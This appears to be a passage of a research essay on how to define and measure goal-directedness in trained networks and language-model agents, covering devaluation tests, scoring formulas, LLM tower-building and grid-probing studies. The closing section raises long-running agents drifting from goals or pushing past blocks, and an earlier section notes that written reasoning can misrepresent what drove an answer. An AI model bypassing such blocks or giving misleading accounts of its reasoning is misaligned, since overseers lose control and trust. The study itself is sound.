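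The trained networks are harder to test because we can't feed them cheese until they are full. We could train the CoinRun agent further in a small room where it loses 10 points for touching a coin, then return it to the start of an ordinary level and withhold all reward. If it no longer set off toward a coin at the far end, it might have passed the test. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend two precautions that would be useful here. One is to compare the machine with an exact copy that hasn't had the new experience, which nobody can do with a rat. The other is to check that its unrelated abilities are intact, since an agent that stays where it is may just have forgotten how to run.

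A network could plan and still fail the test. The Sokoban network can work out which pushes will get a box onto a target, but its attraction to the targets is built into its weights. It has no changing state like hunger that could make a target worth less to it at some times than at others.

### Butlin on what gives a trained network a goal

Butlin's account requires much less than the devaluation test. For him, a system is an agent and has a goal if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. The learning has to use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode. Butlin contrasts the Atari network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The Atari network's actions affected what came next, and its training passed credit back to actions that made later rewards possible. AlexNet's training compared each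 guess with the correct label, and the guess had no effect on which picture came next.

On Butlin's view, a thermostat has no goal because it never learned anything, and AlexNet has none because it never learned from the consequences of its guesses. The CoinRun agent has a goal because it did learn from the consequences of its actions. It keeps that goal after training stops, because its actions still result from that learning. Butlin says this isn't the distinction between goal-directed action and habit, so a network could fail the devaluation test and still have a goal in his sense.

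If an agent's goal comes from the reward that shaped it, the CoinRun agent made a mistake when it ran past the coin. Allowing for mistakes is an advantage of this account, and Bedau thought the systems approach could not do it. But someone predicting where the agent will go next would do better to ignore that goal and expect the agent to move right.

The emphasis on history also has an odd consequence. Engineers could train a second network to copy the first one's moves from examples, as AlexNet learned labels. Butlin says the copy isn't an agent, but if its weights happened to match the first network's, no probe or behavioural test could tell the two apart. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of a human, formed by chance, would not at first be an agent. This position is consistent, but it means that whether a machine has a goal makes no difference to what it will do.

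We could look instead at whether a system reasons at the moment it acts. Butlin replies that neither AlexNet nor the Atari network does much of this, although they produce their outputs for very different reasons. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds a more demanding category, systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead, and argues that these can act for reasons. The Sokoban network wouldn't qualify if we went by its design, which includes no model. But Taufeeque and colleagues found parts of a model inside it, so it seems better to go by what a network has learned to do. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would require a similar ability for any agency at all, the ability to model what would happen if the system acted differently. The Q-learning table can't do this, but the Sokoban network arguably can, within its one game.

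Liljeholm (2021) objects to basing agency on theories of goal-directed behaviour because they conflate control with reward. Someone can control a light without caring whether it is on, and a gambler can win money when none of their choices affected the outcome. The same objection can be made to Butlin's definition, which counts learning about consequences only when that learning promotes feedback such as reward.

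Another objection is that the goals in reinforcement learning come from outside the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports this view, which still grants that such learning is enough for a basic form of agency. Engineers did choose the reward, but the objection applies less clearly to what the network learned from it. The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right was in its weights, and no engineer had chosen moving right as its goal.

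## A mouse choosing its way to cheese, and how to measure a goal from behaviour

Langosco and colleagues had to think of moving the coin to find out that their agent wasn't heading for it. A general test for goals would specify, for any system, what to change and how to score the result. Researchers who propose such tests often explain them with a mouse looking for cheese. This mouse is a small diagram, not a trained network like the one in the mazes. The diagram has a choice, an outcome and arrows showing what affects what, so we can calculate exactly how the mouse does on each test.

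### Changing what the mouse's choices do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, put the mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It lands on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

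0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse goes left, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.3. A mouse that always goes right is doing as well as it can, but it may go right regardless of where the cheese is.

To find out, we change what the mouse's choices lead to and give it enough trials to learn the change. We could put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side 75% of the time.

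| Cheese is usually | Mouse usually lands | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | If it chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the right | Where it chose | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| On the left | Where it chose | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| On the right | On the other side | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| On the left | On the other side | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that is trying to reach the cheese will choose left in the middle two rows and right in the others, while a mouse that just goes right will choose right in all four. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose differently if it learned that its choices had different effects. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other rock would stop the water better, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size.

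Two further checks show what the mouse is adapting to. First, we give it the same chance of cheese wherever it lands. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Second, we stop its choices from affecting where it lands. If its choices still change whenever we move the cheese, it is reacting to the cheese rather than choosing a way to get it.

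An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reward the same way. Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy no longer adapts. On this definition, the CoinRun network is therefore not an agent by itself, although Butlin counts it as one because of how it learned. Ashby's homeostat does better than the thermostat, since it found new settings after Ashby reversed one of its connections.

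To run the test, the experimenter has to be able to alter every link between a choice and its outcome. The proof that the test identifies the right goals also assumes that agents always respond to these changes in the best possible way. The answer depends on what we include in the diagram. If we leave out the cheese, the test will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

### Scoring the mouse in bits

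A mouse that usually goes to the cheese seems to have cheese as its goal to some degree. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) therefore use a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. They start from Dennett's view that ascribing a goal is justified when it helps us predict behaviour. Their score measures how much better we can predict the behaviour by assuming the goal than by guessing at random.

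Their mouse has a dry floor and can tell which side the cheese is on, which is left or right with equal probability. The score is

score = max over *p* in *P*(*U*) of E[ Σ ( log₂ *p*(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ]

- *U* is the candidate goal, written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
- *s* is what the system observes before it acts, *d* is the action it takes, and *n* is the number of actions it could take. The mouse has two.
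- *P*(*U*) is the set of predictions we could make by supposing that the system pursues *U* with some degree of success. For each average utility the system could achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume as little as possible about anything else.
- *p* is one of these predictions, and *p*(*d* | *s*) is the probability it gives to action *d* in situation *s*. A random guess gives every action a probability of 1/*n*.
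- Σ adds up the results if the system makes several decisions, and E takes the average over what the system actually does.
- "max" means that we use whichever *p* predicts the system best.

For this mouse, each *p* is a fixed probability of going to the cheese, whichever side the cheese is on. The best *p* is how often the mouse actually goes to the cheese.

Suppose it goes to the cheese 75% of the time, so that *p* is 0.75. When the mouse goes to the cheese, the prediction beats a random guess by log₂ 0.75 − log₂ 0.5, which is about 0.585. When the mouse goes the other way, the prediction gave that only a 25% chance, so it does worse than a random guess by exactly 1. The average is

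0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.19 bits

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and always right, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If it chooses at random, the best prediction is also a random guess, so the score is 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. Their own example, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, also gets 0.19 in their units, which is 0.28 bits.)

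| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could put a minus sign on the avoiding mouse's score to distinguish the two.

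The score measures evidence, so it grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices by a mouse that always takes the cheese favour the cheese-seeking prediction over the random one by 1,024 to 1. Ten choices by a mouse that takes it 75% of the time typically favour that prediction by less than 4 to 1, but a hundred add up to about 19 bits, far more than the 1 bit from a single choice by the first mouse. A higher total therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger desire for cheese.

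The score also reflects only the situations we test. On Kenton's icy floor, where the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that always goes right gets the full 1 bit for cheese-seeking, even if it would go right whatever we changed. We could instead run all four versions of the icy floor equally often, let the mouse know which one it is in, and score them together. The mouse that always goes right would then get 0, while one that switched sides correctly would still get 1 bit per choice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two methods like this, but leave it to future work.

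The tests also differ in how well they separate an end from the means to it. Suppose the mouse's choices affect how full its stomach is only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for getting cheese as for filling its stomach. Anyone looking for signs of a distant aim can therefore look for them in the steps toward it. But we can't tell from these scores which of the two the mouse is after. To find out, we could give the mouse cheese that doesn't fill it, let it learn this, and see whether it still goes for the cheese, much as psychologists did with the rats and their pellets.

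### Agents and devices

Comparing behaviour with chance leaves out a third possibility, that the system follows a simple rule. Orseau and colleagues, whose comparison of a falling stone with AlphaGo came up earlier, tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" description predicted each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. An "agent" description supposed that the triangle usually took a best route to one of the balloons. Starting from even odds, as before, they got these results:

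| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule would be unlikely to get there. The method classifies the random moves as a device only because it has to choose between two descriptions, both of which fit poorly. MacDermott's score works better for random moves, because it would be close to 0 for any of the balloons.

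On another path, the triangle set off toward one balloon but turned toward a different one before arriving. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only agents with one fixed goal, the device description fitted better. When they allowed agents to change their goal occasionally, the agent description fitted the same path much better.

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, any description of its behaviour is about as short as it can be, so describing it by a goal can't make the description shorter. And because the method uses only what a system actually does, it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

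### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MacDermott's measure by varying the mouse's world. In one variation, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy for getting cheese is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random is following an optimal one. In another, the cheese-craving stone from earlier replaces the mouse, and it also does the best it can. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

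MacDermott's score is 0 in all of these cases, which would defeat a definition based only on whether a system does as well as possible. If every action leads to the same utility, supposing that the system wants that utility gives us no reason to expect one action over another. *P*(*U*) then contains only the random policy, so nothing in it predicts behaviour better than the random policy does. The score is also 0, for the same reason, in Abel and colleagues' example of a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour and so doesn't predict any in particular.

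Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example but are less sure about the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues prove their result for diagrams with no path from the choice to the utility, and someone could reasonably draw a path from the mouse's direction to its ending up in the hole. But the calculation gives 0 however we draw the diagram, as long as both directions have the same utility. If one direction gets the mouse there sooner, the mouse may score above 0 for falling in quickly, but that is a different candidate goal.

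They also point out that 0 is the highest possible score in a grid with no cheese, so every behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed toward cheese. This is correct, but it is a minor problem if we treat the score as evidence, since a mouse in an empty grid gives us no evidence either way. Scheffler's problem of the missing mouse remains, though, because a hungry mouse searching an empty grid gets the same score as a stone, and we can tell them apart only by adding cheese.

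### Which cheese, and what the other mouse is doing

Rajcic and Søgaard ask how finely to describe a goal, which is a harder question. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. They also ask whether a goal of obtaining cheese would be satisfied if someone granted the mouse the legal rights to it. If two of these goals predict the same choices in every situation we test, they get the same score.

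We can tell some of the mouse's possible goals apart easily enough by replacing the cheese with bread, or by letting the mouse take the cheese but not eat it until the next day. But we can always describe the goal more finely, and each new distinction needs another experiment.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues suggests that the problem isn't limited to ties. They simulated a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while wind blew it toward a cliff. They widened the goal in stages from a single square to a larger region, calculating the best policy for each version. The best policy scored 37.8 for the single-square goal but only 18.9 for the widest one. But when they searched for the utility function that best fitted that last policy's behaviour, they found one that scored 35.4 on average.

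This happened because the best policy for reaching the wide region goes to its nearest squares, so it looks like a policy for reaching only those squares. Reaching a few particular squares by accident is also less likely than reaching a wide region, so the narrow goal scores higher. Anyone who picked the highest-scoring goal would have got the designers' goal wrong. To find out whether the rest of the region mattered, we could block the nearest squares and let the system look for a new policy. If it then went to another part of the region, the wider description would be better.

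The last case adds a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese and each takes account of what the other does, so the arrows in the diagram form a loop. MacDermott's measure is defined only for diagrams without loops. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine one mouse seeing the other walk away from the cheese. The mouse walking away may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

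This objection stands. We could treat the second mouse as part of the surroundings, like the ice, and score the first as before. That would work if the second mouse always behaved the same way, but if it learned from the first, the score would soon be out of date.

### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because they think a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, which includes where we draw the system's boundary and which changes in its behaviour we count as adapting. When a person uses a stick to feel their way, for example, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of their surroundings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting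 Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

But a measurement can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. Once we have specified the cheese, the grid and the mouse's two options, everyone who does the calculation correctly will get 0.19 bits for the 75% mouse. We could also calculate a score for the goal of going left, which would be 0 if the mouse goes to the cheese equally often on both sides. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such scores as tools, provided that people state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call such a score a property of the mouse.

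Their criticism is more serious when someone reports a score without saying what it is relative to. If we allow goals about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. A mouse that always turns left would then count as having the goal of turning left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that for the same reason, scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. They also warn that a score may be misleadingly low if nobody thought of the right goal. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first steps take them to different parts of the world.

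A system can also score low because of the kind of mistakes it makes. In the grid with the cliff, the perfect policy scored 37.8 for the intended goal. A policy that usually took the best action but sometimes acted at random scored 2.4, even at the lowest rate of random actions tested. This is probably because the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas random mistakes are just as common beside a cliff as anywhere else.

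Even if we know a system's goal, we can't always predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We know what outcome it is trying to maximise, that it always chooses the treatment it expects to work best, and that it is right about the effects of both treatments on its present patients. It then gets new patients, who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the outcome fit everything we have observed. Under one set, the AI would choose the second treatment, expecting an average result of 0.8 from it and 0.2 from the first, but under the other it would choose the first, expecting 0.8 from it and 0.4 from the second.

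More observations of the original patients wouldn't help, because the two sets of beliefs agree about all of them. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues can at least prove that the AI won't choose a certain action. Such a proof is more likely to be possible when the new condition was already common among the patients we observed. Experimenters can learn more if they can change the surroundings at will. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an earlier result that they can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if they can observe everything relevant and the agent acts optimally in every new environment they design.

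Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking for the goal inside the system would work either. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common sign of it. This is a good reason not to expect one goal detector to work on every network. It is weaker evidence against studying one network closely, since researchers found plans in the Sokoban network by probing its activity while it played. They could then check what they had found by changing that activity and watching where the boxes went.

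## A language model in a grid world, and the search for the goal inside it

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott's score can be low in either case. The same difficulty arises when a language model, a network trained to predict text, acts through a program that carries out the commands it writes. If we tell a model to build the tallest tower it can and the tower is short, the model may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may measure them well but have made little use of that ability.

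### Comparing a model with what it could have done

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has toward the goal in its instructions. Their score is

goal-directedness = (*A* − *R*) / (*B* − *R*)

Here *A* is the model's average result, *R* is the average result of acting at random, and *B* is the average result we would expect if the model used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

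The difficult part is working out *B*. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but a reading is typically off by about 10%. Averaging nine readings of a 9-centimetre block would cut the typical error from 0.9 centimetres to 0.3. Everitt and colleagues estimate *B* like this:

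1. They ask the model, as a separate task, to find the height of a single block, and record how far off its answers are.
2. They take a set of blocks from the tower task and add one of these recorded errors to each true height.
3. They pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and note how tall a tower those blocks would really make.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of about 17.5. The other numbers in this example are invented:

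| | Careless model | Clumsy model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tower (*R*) | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Tower its measuring skill allows (*B*) | 17 cm | 16 cm |
| Tower it builds (*A*) | 16.2 cm | 16 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 0.6 | 1 |

The careless model builds the taller tower but gets the lower score, because it could have done better. The score is undefined for the cheese-craving stone, as it should be, because all three quantities are equal and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

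In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. The researchers separately test whether it can list the possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. In a third task, the model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the report of what happened has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines everything, including measuring the heights.

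### Models that stop measuring too soon

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to score slightly below 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was too small to be certain. Several models scored 1 when they only had to think of an arrangement and name it.

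More able models didn't always score higher. No model did the third task perfectly, but the top two still scored very high on it because they built about as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but no better than the others in the third task, so their scores were lower.

Most of the shortfall came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the heights was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but went ahead without doing so, and its towers were worse than they could have been. In another run, with four blocks, it measured all of them once and the two most promising ones three more times, and built the tallest possible tower.

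A general decline in performance as conversations grow longer can't fully explain the shortfall. When the researchers took the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its measuring skill allowed.

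The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down gave a similar order, with a few exceptions among the Gemini models. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting feature of a model and not just a quirk of one task.

It is less clear that a low score shows a lack of goals. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once does both. Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, not any goal that came from training. They compare a model with both kinds of goal to an animal that also has to save energy. The method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. If it made little effort on either, *B* would be too low and the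 score too high.

The results are also dated. They don't cover any model released after April 2025, so they leave out all the leading models of 2026. Everitt and colleagues tried some models trained to reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies.

### Finding the way to G

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues studied a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a grid as rows of text symbols, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for walls, and instructed it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model wrote some reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right.

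The model could always see the whole grid. The researchers had first tried hiding the parts it hadn't visited, but the model went back over its own path for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. So many of the failures came from a lack of skill that the researchers couldn't have learned much about goals.

The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from no inner walls to a dense maze. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route. The model made no mistakes in open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves were correct in the densest mazes. It also did worse in larger grids.

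The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped A and G. None of these changes significantly affected how well GPT-OSS-20B did. It went wherever the G was, whereas an agent that had only learned to move right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed on the reflected grids.

In some grids, a locked door blocked the only route to G, and the key was elsewhere. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached G in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves in these grids, but 75% of those moves were toward the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached G in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

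Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt itself could also explain the behavior. It described how keys and doors work, gave an example with both, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. A model that applied this advice too broadly would also fetch useless keys. We could test this by removing the advice, or by replacing the key with a symbol that has no associations.

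### A rough map in the model's activity

When the model makes a wrong move, it may be heading somewhere other than G, or heading for G but representing G in the wrong place. The delivery robot with the outdated directory had the second problem. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how the model represents the grid.

The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. The probe took this activity and the coordinates of one square and predicted whether the square contained a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. Repeating this for every square produced a map. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares but was poor at finding walls. It usually found the agent and the goal, but it also labeled several squares around them as containing the agent or goal. Its top prediction for each was less than two squares off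 on average, even in the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the shortest routes on these maps and checked the model's moves against them:

| Grid | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the map | Wrong moves that were correct on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
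| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. Suppose G is two squares to the right of the agent, but the map has it two squares above. Going up would then be a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to look for a goal behind mistakes, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In an open grid, two of the four moves are correct whenever the goal is diagonally away from the agent, so a wrong move will often be correct on an inaccurate map by chance. In the largest grids, 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the map were correct on the real grid, compared with 86.6% in the smallest grids. If the model had been following the map, it should have made wrong moves where the map was wrong. The probe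 probably introduced many of the map's errors, and the model may have had a more accurate picture of the grid than the probe could recover.

The researchers partly allow for this by using several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. The maps then account for more of the model's moves than the real grid does. But each extra position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

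### Plans before and after reasoning

The researchers used another kind of probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by working out each move from the one before. They also compared versions of this probe in different sizes. If the probe had been solving the maze itself, the largest version should have done best, but a medium-sized one did.

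| What the probe predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Random guessing is easy to beat over several moves, because routes often continue in a straight line. A probe that repeated one direction would predict all five moves correctly much more often than random guessing, which succeeds about one time in a thousand. The figures for the next move are more convincing, and they show that the model's activity contains some information about that move.

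Reasoning made the model's next move easier to decode from its activity, but it made longer plans harder to decode and reduced the accuracy of the decoded map from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model keeps a broad picture of the grid and a rough plan until it reasons, and then concentrates on its next move. But a fact that disappears from the activity at one point in the text isn't necessarily lost, because the grid is still in the prompt and the model can draw on it again whenever it produces another word.

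### Changing the activity without changing the move

Researchers edited the plan they had found in the Sokoban network, and the network pushed the boxes along a different route. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, and chose pairs in which no move was correct in both. They then copied the model's activity from its run on one grid into its run on the other.

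They first copied the activity of one layer, which is one stage in the network's processing. They tried three layers and several places in the text, including those where the probes had worked. In 456 attempts, the model's move never changed. Copying the activity of all the layers at once did change the move, but only when done at the grid symbols or just before the model's answer.

Copying every layer at the grid symbols is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer comes close to copying the answer. These results confirm that the model uses the grid, but they don't identify the part of its activity that directs it to G. The researchers think the relevant information is probably spread over many layers. They say the causal link between the probes' readings and the model's behavior is an open question.

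### What would count as finding the goal

Even if an edit to the map had changed the model's route, the edit might only have made G seem to be somewhere else, as with the cheese in the maze network. This matters because, as the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), understanding a system requires knowing its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Both attitudes can be about the same proposition. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war, although the concept "war" may be active in both.

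Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record a goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will win, and then a goal of making that move. The probes on GPT-OSS-20B could supply only judgements, such as that G is near the top right corner, and not the goal of reaching G.

It would be hard to train a probe to find the model's goal. The researchers could train one to find walls because they had many examples in which they already knew where the walls were. Training one to find goals would require many examples in which they already knew what the model's goal was. This is why Chalmers says that probing doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals. The model's written reasoning often mentions goals directly, but Chalmers notes that such reasoning can misrepresent what led to an answer and leave much of it out.

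A probe also detects only what information a state carries. According to Chalmers, many theories of what a state represents also consider how the system uses it. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This is very close to what Arghal and colleagues tested when they compared the model's moves with its map. They recovered something like beliefs from the activity and inferred the goal from those beliefs and the moves. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a more direct method, in which researchers take a candidate state inside the model and check whether it does what an intention or a desire is supposed to do. The single-layer experiments didn't find a state that passed.

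The prompt is a simpler place to look for the goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* suggests that a system is goal-directed in its mechanism if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues that goal. The General Problem Solver clearly fits, and GPT-OSS-20B might too, if we count the instruction to reach G as the goal and the network as the process. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar case for agents that keep a written memory. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, beliefs and desires are internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour, and the sentences in such an agent's memory have both features.

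The evidence for this is better than the evidence from the probes. When the researchers swapped A and G in the text, the model went to the new G just as reliably. But the instruction can't fully explain the model's behavior, because the model also fetched a useless key, which it was never instructed to do.

Other philosophers don't think we need to locate the goal in a particular part of the model. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman called their 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants "an interpretationist guide". In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) also apply interpretationism to language models. Interpretationism covers views like Dennett's, which judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by how well they explain its behaviour, and don't require a separate internal part for each one. An interpretationist could therefore accept that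 GPT-OSS-20B wants to reach G, even though copying single layers had no effect, because that desire explains its moves in rotated grids, reflected grids and grids with doors. The useless keys would be a reason to add a second, weaker desire, or to say the model is confused about what keys are for.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think language models have the representations, but leave open whether they have the dispositions. The grid study gives some support for both, though only in a very small world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical. It grants that a model's words might refer to real things, but argues that this wouldn't show that the model means anything by them, and finds no strong evidence that language models have the kind of agency people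 attribute to them.

Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by using "goal" in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. In that sense even a thermostat has a goal, and GPT-OSS-20B could have one without wanting anything. This seems a reasonable way to study the model, but it doesn't settle what to look for inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard describe research in which brain cells in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task rather than the goal itself. Something similar could be true of GPT-OSS-20B, since a probe estimated its distance from G to within about three steps.

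To help separate the goal from the map, researchers could give the model the same grids but tell it to stay as far from G as possible. Its map should stay much the same, because it would still need to represent where G was, but its moves should change. Any consistent difference in its activity between the two sets of runs would be a better candidate for the goal than the square marked G. If copying that difference into a run with the original instruction made the model move away from G, while the map still had G in the right place, researchers would have good evidence that they had changed its goal.

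## Language-model agents on long tasks, which drift from a goal or push past a block

GPT-OSS-20B only had to cross a small grid, but companies now give language models jobs that take many hours and thousands of actions. An agent on a job this long has many chances to drift from its goal or to meet an obstacle it should not bypass.

### How the agent works

A language model does nothing until someone sends it text, and it stops when it has written its reply. To turn it into an agent, engineers put it inside an ordinary program that runs a loop:

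1. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command, such as an order to open a file.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The program returns to step 1, unless the model has declared the job finished or has used up its allowance of time or text.

An agent's goal is usually a sentence or two in its instructions. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next (Natangelo, 2025, *The Narrative Continuity Test*), so the program has to send the whole text again each time. The agent's "memory" is mostly notes that the program stores and puts back into the text. When the text gets too long for the model to take in, the program has to cut or summarise it, and the agent loses anything left out.

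A language-model agent that works on one job for ten hours persists for three reasons. Training has disposed the model to carry on with whatever job the text describes, the text supplies the job, and the program keeps calling the model. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, that such agents still depend on outside instructions and that their memory is largely external.

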